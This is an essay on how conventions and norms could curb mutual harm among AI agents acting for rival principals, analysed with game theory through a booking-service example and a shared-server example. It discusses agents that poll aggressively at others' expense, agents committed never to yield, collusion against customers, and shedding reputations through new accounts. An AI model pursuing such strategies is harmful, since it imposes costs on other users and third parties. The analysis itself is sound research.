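# How conventions for avoiding mutual harm could emerge among AI agents of rival principals

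## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. They search websites, call other software, book and buy things, and some steer vehicles. Many now run on a large language model and are called LLM agents. Different people and companies deploy AI agents, so agents with unrelated or opposed tasks meet on the same servers, marketplaces and roads, where one agent's work can damage another's. Philosophers and economists have long studied how people in this position come to avoid harming each other without a common authority, but whether AI agents can do so is a newer question.

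Suppose two travellers each have an assistant watching for a cheap seat on the same booking service. The service can answer sixty requests a minute, with no limit per user. An assistant that asks once a minute will sometimes learn of a seat too late. An assistant that uses all sixty requests will rarely miss one, but the other assistant's requests will then wait in a queue or fail. Either assistant can do this, and if both try, requests arrive faster than the service can answer them and both travellers hear about seats late.

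Each traveller is the *principal* of an assistant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for whoever an agent acts for, whether a person, a group or some other entity. Principals are *rivals* when a gain for one can be a loss for the other. They need not be enemies or even know of each other; two people who want the same seat are temporarily rivals. A *side effect* is a consequence of an agent's work that is not part of its task. The side effects that matter here affect somebody else, and economists call them externalities. For example, neither traveller asked for a stranger's searches to slow down. Several agents are in a situation of *mutual harm* when each can impose side effects on the others. The paper gives a related example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. It warns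 of the same problem on roads, communication networks and web services once profit-seeking companies use agents there.

The question is whether restraint can appear in such settings *without a shared reward*. This excludes cases where agents have a common objective, such as a warehouse company's fleet of robots moving its own stock. It also excludes cases where a single operator trains all the agents together and can reward each one for sparing the rest. Neither traveller can do this with the other's assistant. For the same reason, Hammond and colleagues doubt that requiring every agent to use one learning algorithm, or altering the agents' objectives, would work when self-interested developers build the agents separately. Even two perfectly loyal assistants will get in each other's way if the travellers' interests diverge. The two assistants may still run on the same commercial model, since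 copies of one model can be given opposed tasks. Their similarity may even help each predict the other.

### Four ways restraint can arise

An observer who checks the booking service a week later might find both assistants polling it at a low rate. The observer could not tell why from the traffic alone, but whether the restraint lasts if a third assistant arrives or seats run short depends on the reason for it.

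One possibility is a *convention*. The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of conventions in 1969 that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls arguably the received view. In it, a convention solves a recurring coordination problem, where the parties want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in five clauses:

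- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
- everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, if at least all but one conformed to that.

All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention because each driver prefers the right when everyone else drives there, though it would have worked just as well for everyone to drive on the left. Conventions can arise without an agreement, as in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising to.

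A pattern is therefore a convention if each assistant serves its own principal best by keeping to it while the other does, and if a different pattern could also have worked. Suppose that two requests arriving in the same second both fail, and that one assistant settles on even seconds and the other on odd ones. This is a convention. An assistant that used the other's second would make both requests fail, so neither gains by switching, and the reverse assignment would have worked equally well. A rule that each assistant asks only once a minute is not a convention, because each traveller would do better if their own assistant asked more often while the other kept to the rule.

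A convention also holds only within the population that shares it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of yielding to the left, then put the two in simulated traffic together. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Agents of rival principals may well have learned different conventions too, so they could fail to coordinate even if each convention works on its own.

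Where agents can gain by breaking the pattern, restraint needs other support, usually thought to be a *norm*. In *The Emergence of Norms*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems inherent in certain types of social situation. *Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2016) reports that her cases include paying taxes, keeping promises and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn. In such situations, people cannot easily reach the result that is better for all of them without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions". A sanction is a penalty that others impose on whoever breaks the rule. She thought the need was greatest where the participants are many and hard to identify, as the users of a public web service often are.

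Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm precisely enough to test. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and are perhaps ready to punish or reward them. A norm can therefore exist while people ignore it, because these conditions are no longer met, and members who see others defect will go back to pursuing their own interest.

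The booking service can test for a norm by showing an assistant that the others now poll at full speed, or that nobody expects it to hold back. If the assistant then stops holding back, and faster polling would have benefited it all along, its restraint rested on a norm. If it keeps polling gently whatever the others do, it has neither a norm nor a convention, but something closer to Bicchieri's habit of brushing one's teeth, which does not depend on whether other people brush theirs. LLM agents may have such a habit, since a developer may have trained a model to be considerate towards websites in general. This protects others, but it leaves the agent's principal open to exploitation by anyone whose agent lacks the habit.

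Bicchieri's account lets us ask what a program prefers or expects, because it does not depend on conscious deliberation. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show in what someone would do under different circumstances. With software, an experimenter can create those circumstances and observe the response.

It is harder to explain why agents would comply with a norm. Bicchieri lists fear of sanctions, the wish to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as legitimate. Fear and the wish to please have little force when nobody can observe the act or trace it to whoever did it. The operator of the booking service may see only a network address behind each request, so any sanction first requires *attribution*, which means finding out which agent and which principal caused a harm.

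Philosophers disagree about what separates conventions from norms. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because people reproach or distrust someone who deviates against everybody's wishes, including the deviator's own. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without treating it as binding. Robert Sugden uses the term "convention" more broadly than Lewis. He counts "whoever already holds the thing keeps it" as a possible convention. Lewis's definition excludes this rule because it requires each party to want everyone to do the same, whereas a holder who stands firm wants the other party to give way. Lewis's narrower usage has the advantage of distinguishing restraint that a party loses nothing by keeping from restraint that each party is tempted to drop.

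An *explicit agreement* is easier to recognise. The parties, or agents acting for them, exchange commitments. Restraint results from such an agreement if each side accepted a limit in a message or contract and would not have held back without it. Two assistants have an explicit agreement if they write to each other and agree to use different halves of each minute, but not if they drift into alternate seconds without communicating. An agreement settles who does what but does not by itself give the parties a reason to comply. If the split only prevents collisions, self-interest will sustain it, but if it caps requests that both sides would like to make, something must deter cheating.

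The remaining possibility is an *imposed rule*, which somebody outside the group sets and enforces. For example, the operator might start refusing more than ten requests a minute from any one account. The test is to switch off the limiter and see whether polling climbs again. Bicchieri distinguishes legal rules, which have formal sanctions, from social norms, whose sanctions, if any, are informal (gossip, open censure, ostracism). Ullmann-Margalit, in Sunstein's summary, expected authorities to dictate the solution whenever a coordination problem is new, because custom has had no time to grow. Many encounters between agents of rival principals are new in this sense. An imposed rule can also become a convention, for example if the operator announces the odd-and-even scheme and later stops enforcing it, but the assistants still follow it.

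A pattern will not necessarily arise just because it would help everyone. Ullmann-Margalit offered a "rational reconstruction" of norms, an account of how a norm could come about and why it would make sense, without claiming that events took that course. Sunstein wonders whether it would be simpler to drop the talk of emergence and discuss only what norms do, and he regards the link between function and origin as an empirical matter. The objection applies equally to software. Both travellers might be better off if both assistants polled slowly, but that is no evidence that the assistants will do so.

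### Why penalties for side effects do not settle the matter

AI researchers have studied side effects for years, mostly in settings with a single agent. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and trace them to what the agent's model leaves out. One of their examples is a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians as intended, then drives through a puddle without slowing and soaks them.

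A much-studied remedy makes the agent pay for changing its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give its general form:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is usually the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. The function d measures distance from this baseline, for instance by how many states the agent has made unreachable, or by how much it has changed its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The weight λ sets how much that distance counts against the task. Someone still has to specify which changes are bad, a weakness that Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a chemical plant. An agent that loses reward for every kilogram of waste may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more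 waste but only as harmless gas.

Between rivals, we still need to specify whom a side effect is bad for. The delay on the booking service hurts the other traveller, but the assistant's own principal, or a developer competing for that principal's business, chooses the penalty weight λ. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the balance between task and side effect depend on the user's tolerance, which is sensible when the broken vase belongs to the user. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the problem as a game between an assistant and its designer, who reveals the true objective only after a delay. The best policy weighs present reward against the ability to pursue whatever objective the designer reveals. An assistant built on that model would protect a stranger's searches only so far as its own designer might come to care about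 them. A traveller who accepts a large λ also loses seats to a rival who accepts no penalty, so rivals face the original problem again when they choose the penalty.

Research on side effects among several agents mostly assumes a cooperative team. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that do no harm singly but block a corridor for human workers when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor computes a joint penalty R for the blockage and divides it. For each robot i it finds R_i, the lowest joint penalty that this robot alone could have brought about, say by carrying a smaller load. It then calculates

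b_i = ½ (R_max + ε + R − R_i)

where R_max is the largest joint penalty possible and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Robot i's blame is its share of the sum of all the b values, multiplied by R. Take a joint penalty of 10, also the maximum, and two robots, one of which could have cut it to 2 and the other only to 8. Ignoring ε, their b values are 9 and 6, so they take 6 and 4 points of blame. Each robot then plans again, putting its task first and its blame second.

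The arithmetic might also help with attribution among rivals, if an operator could see enough of the traffic. The rest of the scheme does not carry over, because it needs a monitor with a settled model of what counts as harm and agents that adopt the penalties they are given. A rival principal has no reason to let its agents adopt them. This is part of a wider gap in research on multi-agent systems, most of which, Hammond and colleagues observe, dealt until recently with either pure cooperation or pure competition.

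### Who bears the harm

Some harms affect both sides, including the agent that causes them. If two assistants send requests that block each other, neither gets an answer. Similarly, a collision between two self-driving cars would harm each far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it. Both sides already have reason to avoid such harms, but each needs to know how the other will try to avoid them, and a convention can provide that information.

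Other harms benefit whoever causes them. An assistant that polls constantly gets its traveller the cheap seat, while someone else bears the delay. Each traveller gains when their own assistant polls excessively and loses when the rival's does, so knowing what the rival will do is not enough to produce restraint. Bicchieri argues that situations like this are where norms make people take account of the harm they impose on others, and that such norms would be unnecessary if most people were benevolent towards strangers. Escaping such a situation is not always desirable. In an example Sunstein takes from Ullmann-Margalit, antitrust law deliberately keeps competitors in it. *Collusion* is restraint among competitors that benefits them at the expense of outsiders such as customers.

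Some harms run in only one direction. A pedestrian splashed by a car cannot splash it back. On the booking service, one traveller might pay for priority access, which lets that traveller's assistant crowd out the other assistant's requests without being slowed in return. The weaker party then cannot retaliate or offer restraint in exchange for restraint. Its protection has to come from an outside rule, a payment, or the stronger party's scruples.

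Ullmann-Margalit's classification is similar to this one. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, matches norms of honour to situations in which selfish action is advantageous, norms of driving to coordination, and norms of private property to inequality. Inequality in her sense means a standing advantage for one party, which is broader than a one-way harm. In her analysis, norms that grow up around such an advantage tend to protect it, and their "air of impersonality" hides the exercise of power behind them. For example, if the assistants of non-paying users learned always to give way to those of paying users, their interactions would look orderly but would favour the paying users.

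The same act can cause a different kind of harm as conditions change. Heavy polling benefits the traveller whose agent does it when the booking service is under moderate load. If the load becomes extreme, the service stops responding to anyone, including the heaviest user, so both travellers have a self-interested reason to want less polling.

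## Theory: harms that both sides want to avoid

When a clash would hurt both sides, each wants to avoid it but may still hope the other will give way. Suppose two companies each send an agent to run a job on a shared server, and both agents want the same hour. If both start, the jobs corrupt each other's data and both companies lose work. Game theorists call this contest Hawk-Dove or Chicken, and biologists use it to study how animals settle disputes over food and territory.

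### The contest in numbers

Let the hour be worth 10 to each company, and let a clash cost each of them 10. If only one agent insists, it gets the hour and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they share the hour or toss for it, which is worth 5 to each on average. The payoffs to the agent choosing the row are:

| | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | −10 | 10 |
| Yield | 0 | 5 |

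Yielding is better against an agent that insists (0 rather than −10), and insisting is better against one that yields (10 rather than 5). This gives two Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In each, one agent insists and the other yields. But two agents in identical positions have no way to pick between these equilibria, since nothing marks either as the one that should yield.

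There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent insists at random with the same probability p. Insisting and yielding must then pay equally well, because otherwise an agent would drop the worse option:

−10p + 10(1 − p) = 0 × p + 5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 10 − 20p = 5 − 5p, so p = 1/3. Each agent insists one time in three and has an expected payoff of 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. Both insist in one meeting out of nine. Only these clashes are wasteful, because the two agents' payoffs total 10 in every other case.

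Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, derived the general formula for animals. If winning is worth V and injury loses D, where D is greater than V, animals in a stable population escalate, or insist, with probability V/D. Two animals that fight have equal chances of winning, so each expects (V − D)/2, and setting V = 10 and D = 30 reproduces the table. Insisting does better than yielding when fewer than a third of animals insist and worse when more do, so the population tends to return to that rate.

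People playing this game clash more often than the formula predicts. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) recruited 640 people, mostly students in Sydney, and used payoffs one-fifth the size of those above. Each person played 32 rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. In the sessions that opened with this game and gave players no information about their opponents, people insisted 49% of the time, and 29% of meetings ended in a clash. On the scale used here, they earned about 0.65 per meeting instead of the predicted 3.33.

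### Letting an observable difference decide

Now suppose both agents follow the rule "whoever came first keeps it". The first to arrive insists and the latecomer yields, so they never clash. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 5. No arrangement can give both agents a higher average, because the hour is worth only 10 in total.

Neither side gains by deviating from the rule. A latecomer that insists gets −10 instead of 0. A first-comer that yields gets 5 instead of 10, because the latecomer is also yielding. Agents that follow the rule average 5. Among them, an agent that ignores the order of arrival averages 0 if it always insists, 2.5 if it always yields and 1.67 if it insists one time in three. Two agents that always yielded would also average 5, but either could gain by insisting.

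Arriving first settles the dispute only because both agents can observe it and it puts them in different roles. It doesn't change the value of the hour or the harm from a clash. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry, and give the example of the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer. Biologists call the strategy of fighting as owner and retreating as intruder "bourgeois". The opposite rule, under which the discoverer gives way, is equally stable. Both rules are examples of a correlated equilibrium, a concept the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, each party acts on a signal, and none gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. The order of arrival is the signal here, as a traffic light is at an intersection.

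The economist Robert Sugden used this reasoning to ask where rights come from. In *Property*, Sugden (2005) takes up David Hume's claim that property is at root a convention that "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", and asks whether self-interested people could develop such rules without formal law. In *Property as Emergent Order*, Crawford (2022) argues that many basic norms for dealing with scarcity did arise without courts or legislatures. In a cinema, for example, people leave an occupied seat to whoever took it first. Such rules fall outside Lewis's definition of a convention, since a latecomer who gives way would be better off if the first-comer broke the rule and gave way too. They do fit the definition in *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996), where a convention is an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium.

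Software agents could observe many differences of this kind, such as the time stamps on their requests, which account owns a file, or their places in a published queue. Some would work better than others, because both agents have to see the same difference. Clocks on separate machines disagree, and a request can be in transit while another arrives, so two agents may each conclude that they came first. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when contestants have imperfect information about their roles. If each agent independently misreads the order one time in ten, they clash in 9% of meetings and average 3.65. If each misreads it one time in eight, the rule is hardly better than insisting at random. A single log kept by the server would prevent most of these errors.

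The difference must also be hard to fake. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model of bluffing, animals that exaggerate their size spread through the population if opponents cannot detect the bluff. Similarly, an agent that writes its own time stamps could backdate them. Even with accurate time stamps, if the first request wins everything, each agent has a reason to ask earlier and more often, which recreates the excessive polling on the booking service. Assigning places in the queue by lot removes the reward for asking earlier.

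### How one convention displaces the others

"First come", "last come" and "the lower account number goes first" would all work as rules, but agents with no common designer still have to arrive at the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people look for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone and that each expects the others to notice. Sugden, quoted in Collins (2013), *Spontaneous order*, develops the idea by arguing that perfectly rational players with no experience would not have enough information to solve Chicken, while ordinary people with some experience and imagination might find it easy. Conventions can then spread by analogy. When Sugden first came to a narrow bridge, he expected the driver closer to it to have right of way, as in "first come, first served", and other drivers turned out to expect the same.

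LLM agents learn from human writing, so they may share many of these associations. That would initially favor "first come" over account numbers. But agents can also learn different practices, as Hammond and colleagues found with the two emergency-vehicle rules.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a population can settle on a convention with much less than the common knowledge Lewis required. In Young's model, different players meet repeatedly to play the same game. Each player sees an incomplete sample of past play and usually chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. Later players respond to early accidents, and a pattern that becomes more common than others tends to reinforce itself. Mistakes can still overturn an established convention, but some conventions take more mistakes to overturn than others. When mistakes are very rare, the population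 typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium over the long run.

This need not be the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Suppose agents on a shared service can take turns by the second or by the half-second. If both use half-seconds, each gets 6, and if both use whole seconds, each gets 5. If they differ, the half-second agent gets 0 and the whole-second agent gets 3. An agent that expects a share x of the others to use half-seconds compares 6x with 3x + 5(1 − x), so half-seconds are better only if x is above 5/8. Whole seconds are therefore safer for an agent that is unsure what others will do. Suppose each newcomer looks at ten past choices and picks the better response to them. A newcomer to a population that uses whole seconds switches only if at least seven of the ten were mistakes, while four mistakes are enough in a population that uses half-seconds. If one choice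 in a hundred is a mistake, a sample with four is roughly a million times as likely as one with seven. The population therefore uses whole seconds nearly all the time, although everyone would earn more with half-seconds.

The long run can also take a very long time to arrive, since even four mistakes in ten are rare. Meanwhile, neighbouring populations can get stuck with different conventions. Young's 1996 article gives the example of New South Wales and Victoria, whose different rail gauges long forced a mechanical switch for every train between Sydney and Melbourne. Young's model does not favour "first come" over "last come", because their payoffs are mirror images and the same number of mistakes overturns either. Which one becomes the convention therefore has to depend on an analogy or an early accident.

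A convention can also be stable and very unfair, especially if it relies on a difference that stays the same from one meeting to the next, such as the type of account, instead of one that changes, such as the order of arrival. If standard accounts always yield to premium ones, the premium side gets 10 every time and the standard side gets 0. The standard side still has no reason to insist on its own, because doing so would give it −10.

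In another part of their experiment, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis had players draw red or blue cards from a shuffled pack and told them the colour of each opponent. Sixteen of these sessions began with the Hawk-Dove game. In fifteen of them, players of one colour came to insist and players of the other to yield, on average by the middle of the 32 rounds. Clashes occurred in 21% of meetings, compared with 29% without colours. The 21% includes the early rounds and meetings between players of the same colour, for which colour was no guide. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) found a similar contrast when people could change their choices continuously over 120 seconds. Players matched within a single population came close to the random equilibrium. When the experimenters divided the same players into two populations, play moved clearly towards one side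 insisting and the other yielding.

An unequal convention may also prevent a better outcome. After the colour sessions, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis added a cooperative option. On the present scale, it gave each player 15 if both chose it, but a player who insisted while the other cooperated got 20. Players of the disadvantaged colour cooperated with each other in about 90% of their late meetings. In meetings between the two colours, mutual cooperation almost never happened, and in 81% of cases one player still insisted while the other yielded. The order in which people played the two games made a large difference to how they treated each other. When the cooperative option was available from the start, a colour convention formed in only one of eight sessions.

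Even a rule that treats both sides equally can waste the resource. Under "first come", a routine backup keeps the hour even if an urgent repair arrives a second later. The repair agent is still better off yielding than clashing, so the rule persists, although the hour would have been worth more to the repair agent's company.

### Agents that never yield

The agents described so far adapt to each other, but a principal might do better with one that cannot. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realises this, the other driver has to yield. One of Schelling's methods is to negotiate through an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, and to let the opponent see this. A company could do the same by telling its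 software never to give up a slot and then going offline.

If the other company's agent recognises the unyielding agent and adapts, the first company gets 10 and the second gets 0. If both companies send unyielding agents, each gets −10. If neither does, the agents follow the first-come rule and average 5 each. These are the numbers in the original table, so the principals now face the same contest when they choose their agents. A company that expects to meet an unyielding agent does better with one that can yield, so the companies will not necessarily all choose unyielding agents. But if they choose without seeing each other's choice, both may well send unyielding agents, which then crash. Schelling describes a similar case in which two bargainers commit themselves by letter, and if their letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible positions.

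Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied a related problem with two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner can pay its manager partly for sales, which makes the manager produce more. If the rival manager knows this, he cuts his own output in response. The following profits are for firms with the same costs, as fractions of a common base that depends only on demand and cost. If neither owner rewards sales, each firm earns 0.111. If only one does, Fershtman and Judd's formulas imply that its firm can earn 0.125 while the rival earns 0.0625. In equilibrium both owners reward sales and each firm earns 0.08, which is less than if neither did, but neither owner gains by being the first to stop.

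The direction of this effect depends on how the rival responds. When firms compete on price in Fershtman and Judd's model, a manager who charges more leads the rival to charge more too, so owners make their managers less aggressive and both firms profit at their customers' expense. The contest over the server is closer to the first case, because the best response to an agent that insists is to back down. The effect also weakens as the number of competitors grows, and in Fershtman and Judd's quantity model, owners with very many competitors go back to rewarding profit alone.

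An unyielding agent gains nothing from its stubbornness unless others know about it. Schelling calls a commitment that the opponent cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility". Suppose a fifth of the agents on the server never yield, nobody can tell which ones they are, and the rest follow the first-come rule. The rule-followers average 3 and the unyielding agents average −2. The gap stays at 5 points as long as no more than a third of the agents are unyielding. Beyond that, first-comers do better to give way to strangers, and the rule breaks down. Secrecy removes the reward for stubbornness, but the clashes still hurt everyone. Public instructions, by contrast, let the second company avoid a clash but also let the first company profit from its head start.

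A company can escape this by binding its agent to the rule instead of to the slot. It publishes instructions for its agent to insist whenever it came first and yield whenever it came second, whatever agent it meets. Against this agent, a rival that never yields averages 0 and a rival that follows the rule averages 5, so the other company has good reason to send a rule-follower. Schelling similarly observed that a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed. Timing matters, because if the rival's unyielding agent is already running, an agent that holds to the rule loses an average of 5 per meeting. The other company must also be able to verify that the agent follows its published instructions.

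Repeated contact can partly replace published instructions, since agents that meet often can learn how the others behave. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives this way. But an agent with a reputation for never yielding may win more concessions unless the others accept some clashes to discourage it. The same kind of retaliation can restrain harms that benefit whoever causes them. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly. The risk of conflict rises as the responder's view gets noisier. Repetition can deter aggressive claims if the claimant sees the same signal as the responder, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. A server log open to both agents would provide such a shared signal, provided that a company cannot escape its record by opening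 a new account.

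## Theory: harms that pay the one who causes them

On the booking service, let aggressive polling gain the agent's principal g = 2 and cost the other principal h = 3. Measured against both agents holding back, the payoffs to the agent choosing the row are:

| | Other holds back | Other polls aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −3 |
| Poll aggressively | 2 | −1 |

An agent scores 2 more by polling aggressively, whatever the other agent does. If they meet only once, both therefore poll aggressively and end with −1 each, although both could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A signal such as the order of arrival doesn't remove the incentive to poll aggressively.

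### Retaliation between two agents that keep meeting

If the same two agents meet again and again, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each holds back until the other polls aggressively, and then polls aggressively forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on the next meeting compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next meeting. An agent that breaks the peace gains 2 now and loses h − g = 1 in every later meeting. The later losses have a total weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is at least as good if

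g ≤ (h − g) × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/h

Here the threshold is 2/3. If δ reflects only the chance of meeting again, the agents must expect at least three meetings, counting the present one.

This is a special case of what economists call the folk theorem. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that sufficiently patient players who see each other's every move can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Such outcomes include both even and very lopsided splits, and endless aggressive polling also remains an equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that players must coordinate on the equilibrium they want, which the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem. So if δ is above 2/3, restraint can last once both agents expect it, but they may never come to expect it.

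### When the victim is unsure who did it

A slow response on a busy service may be the rival's doing, but it may also come from some other user or a fault. Suppose the agents trace a harm to its author with probability q, never accuse an innocent party, and carry on as before when they cannot trace it. The offender's expected future loss shrinks by the factor q, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ g / (g + q(h − g))

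With perfect tracing, the threshold is 2/3 again. At q = 0.25 it is 2/2.25, or about 0.89, so the agents must expect nine meetings instead of three. At q = 0.1 they must expect 21. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to offend once and for one that plans to keep offending until it is caught, because each offence brings the same gain and the same risk.

False accusations would make restraint harder still. If agents relying on the logs blame an innocent agent in one meeting out of a hundred, permanent retaliation starts after a hundred meetings on average, even if nobody ever misbehaves. An agent that expects restraint to end anyway loses less by causing harm now. The agents can limit the damage by retaliating for a fixed number of meetings and then forgiving, but this weakens the deterrent. Even with perfect tracing, retaliation must last at least three meetings to outweigh a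 gain of 2, and three are enough only if δ is at least about 0.81. At q = 0.25, it must last at least nine.

### Many agents that rarely meet twice

Agents on the web deal mostly with strangers. If 1,000 agents meet in random pairs with δ = 0.99, each expects a hundred meetings, but a victim expects to meet the same offender again only about 0.1 times. The victim's retaliation would therefore reduce the offender's payoff by about 0.1, far less than the gain of 2 from the harm. If every later partner retaliated, the offender would lose 99, so retaliation by about one in fifty of them would be enough to offset the gain.

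Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that sanctions by others can replace the victim's own. In one of Kandori's results, agents know only their own experience. Each holds back until a partner polls aggressively against it, then polls aggressively against everyone. Its later partners do the same, so the aggression spreads through the population until it reaches the original offender. According to Wolitzky, it spreads fast enough that the number of meetings agents must expect for the threat to deter them grows roughly with the logarithm of the population.

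This scheme punishes the whole community for one offence. The economist Glenn Ellison found in 1994 that cooperation can survive very rare mistakes if the community restarts it from time to time, but agents that always defect are a harder problem. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya gave each player a small, fixed chance of being such an agent. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then come close to those of universal defection, however patient the other players are. If an ordinary agent starts to defect all the time, the population looks as if it had one more agent of this kind. That number varies by chance anyway in a large population, so the others cannot respond much to the difference.

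The same result holds even when agents can recognise their partners, if any given pair seldom meets. Each meeting reveals only whether one partner held back, so an agent would need about as many meetings as there are agents to keep track of them all. Gossip restores cooperation in Wolitzky and Sugaya's model, because when partners can tell each other what they know about everyone else, the information passed in each meeting grows with the population.

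Kandori's other main result uses labels instead of gossip. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises it systematically, patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. But if the label records only that an agent polled aggressively, an agent that retaliates against an offender will look like an offender too. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a rule that avoids this. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke it, so justified retaliation counts as good conduct. In their model, with permanent identities, modest turnover and an error rate below 10%, average payoffs fall short of full cooperation by at most twice the error rate.

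A useful record also has to identify individuals. If agents can see only the total load on the service, each one's effect on that total shrinks as the population grows, and so does any incentive based on it. A penalty that slows everyone down whenever traffic gets too high is even weaker because, according to Wolitzky, the patience players need for it to work rises almost exponentially with their number. The people who supply the record also need a reason to be honest. eBay sellers used to retaliate against bad ratings by giving bad ratings in return, until 2008, when the company stopped letting them rate buyers.

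### Who punishes, and who punishes those who don't

An agent loses nothing by polling aggressively in retaliation, but many other sanctions, such as investigating an offender or filing a complaint, take effort that benefits everyone else. Each agent is therefore better off leaving them to the others, which creates a second social dilemma. People often punish even when it leaves them worse off, but a self-interested program would need an incentive.

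In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer model to study whether punishment could deter such harms. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, losing 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differ in boldness (how much risk of being seen they accept) and vengefulness (how likely they are to punish). After every four rounds the more successful agents leave more offspring, with occasional mutations. In this version punishers lose points that other agents keep, so vengefulness dies out and defection takes over.

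Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. An agent that sees another leave a defection unpunished can punish that agent, again losing 2 points to make the other lose 9. The norm against defection took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, each of which lasted 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once the norm is established and punishment is nearly certain, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and a witness who fails to punish them is just as unlikely to be seen. Vengefulness then no longer affects how well an agent does, so it can drift downwards until bold agents prosper again.

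The outcome also depends on details that nobody would know for a real population. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the payoff losses from metapunishment by ten, for both the punisher and the punished, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, it survived in almost all runs, because more frequent offences exposed more of the agents that failed to punish. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm would be unlikely to last unless an agent's readiness to punish offenders was tied to its readiness to punish lenient witnesses, but *The evolution of metanorms* did not find that link necessary.

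For agents on the booking service, a metanorm would require even more attribution than an ordinary norm. Somebody would have to know which agent polled aggressively and which agents noticed but didn't punish it.

### New accounts for old offenders

Reputations and labels deter an offender only if it cannot shed them. An agent that can open free accounts can poll aggressively, abandon its account and return as a newcomer. If the others trust newcomers, it loses at most the price of a new account. If it is caught and has to replace its account after one offence in four, an account would have to cost at least 8 to cancel a gain of 2 per offence.

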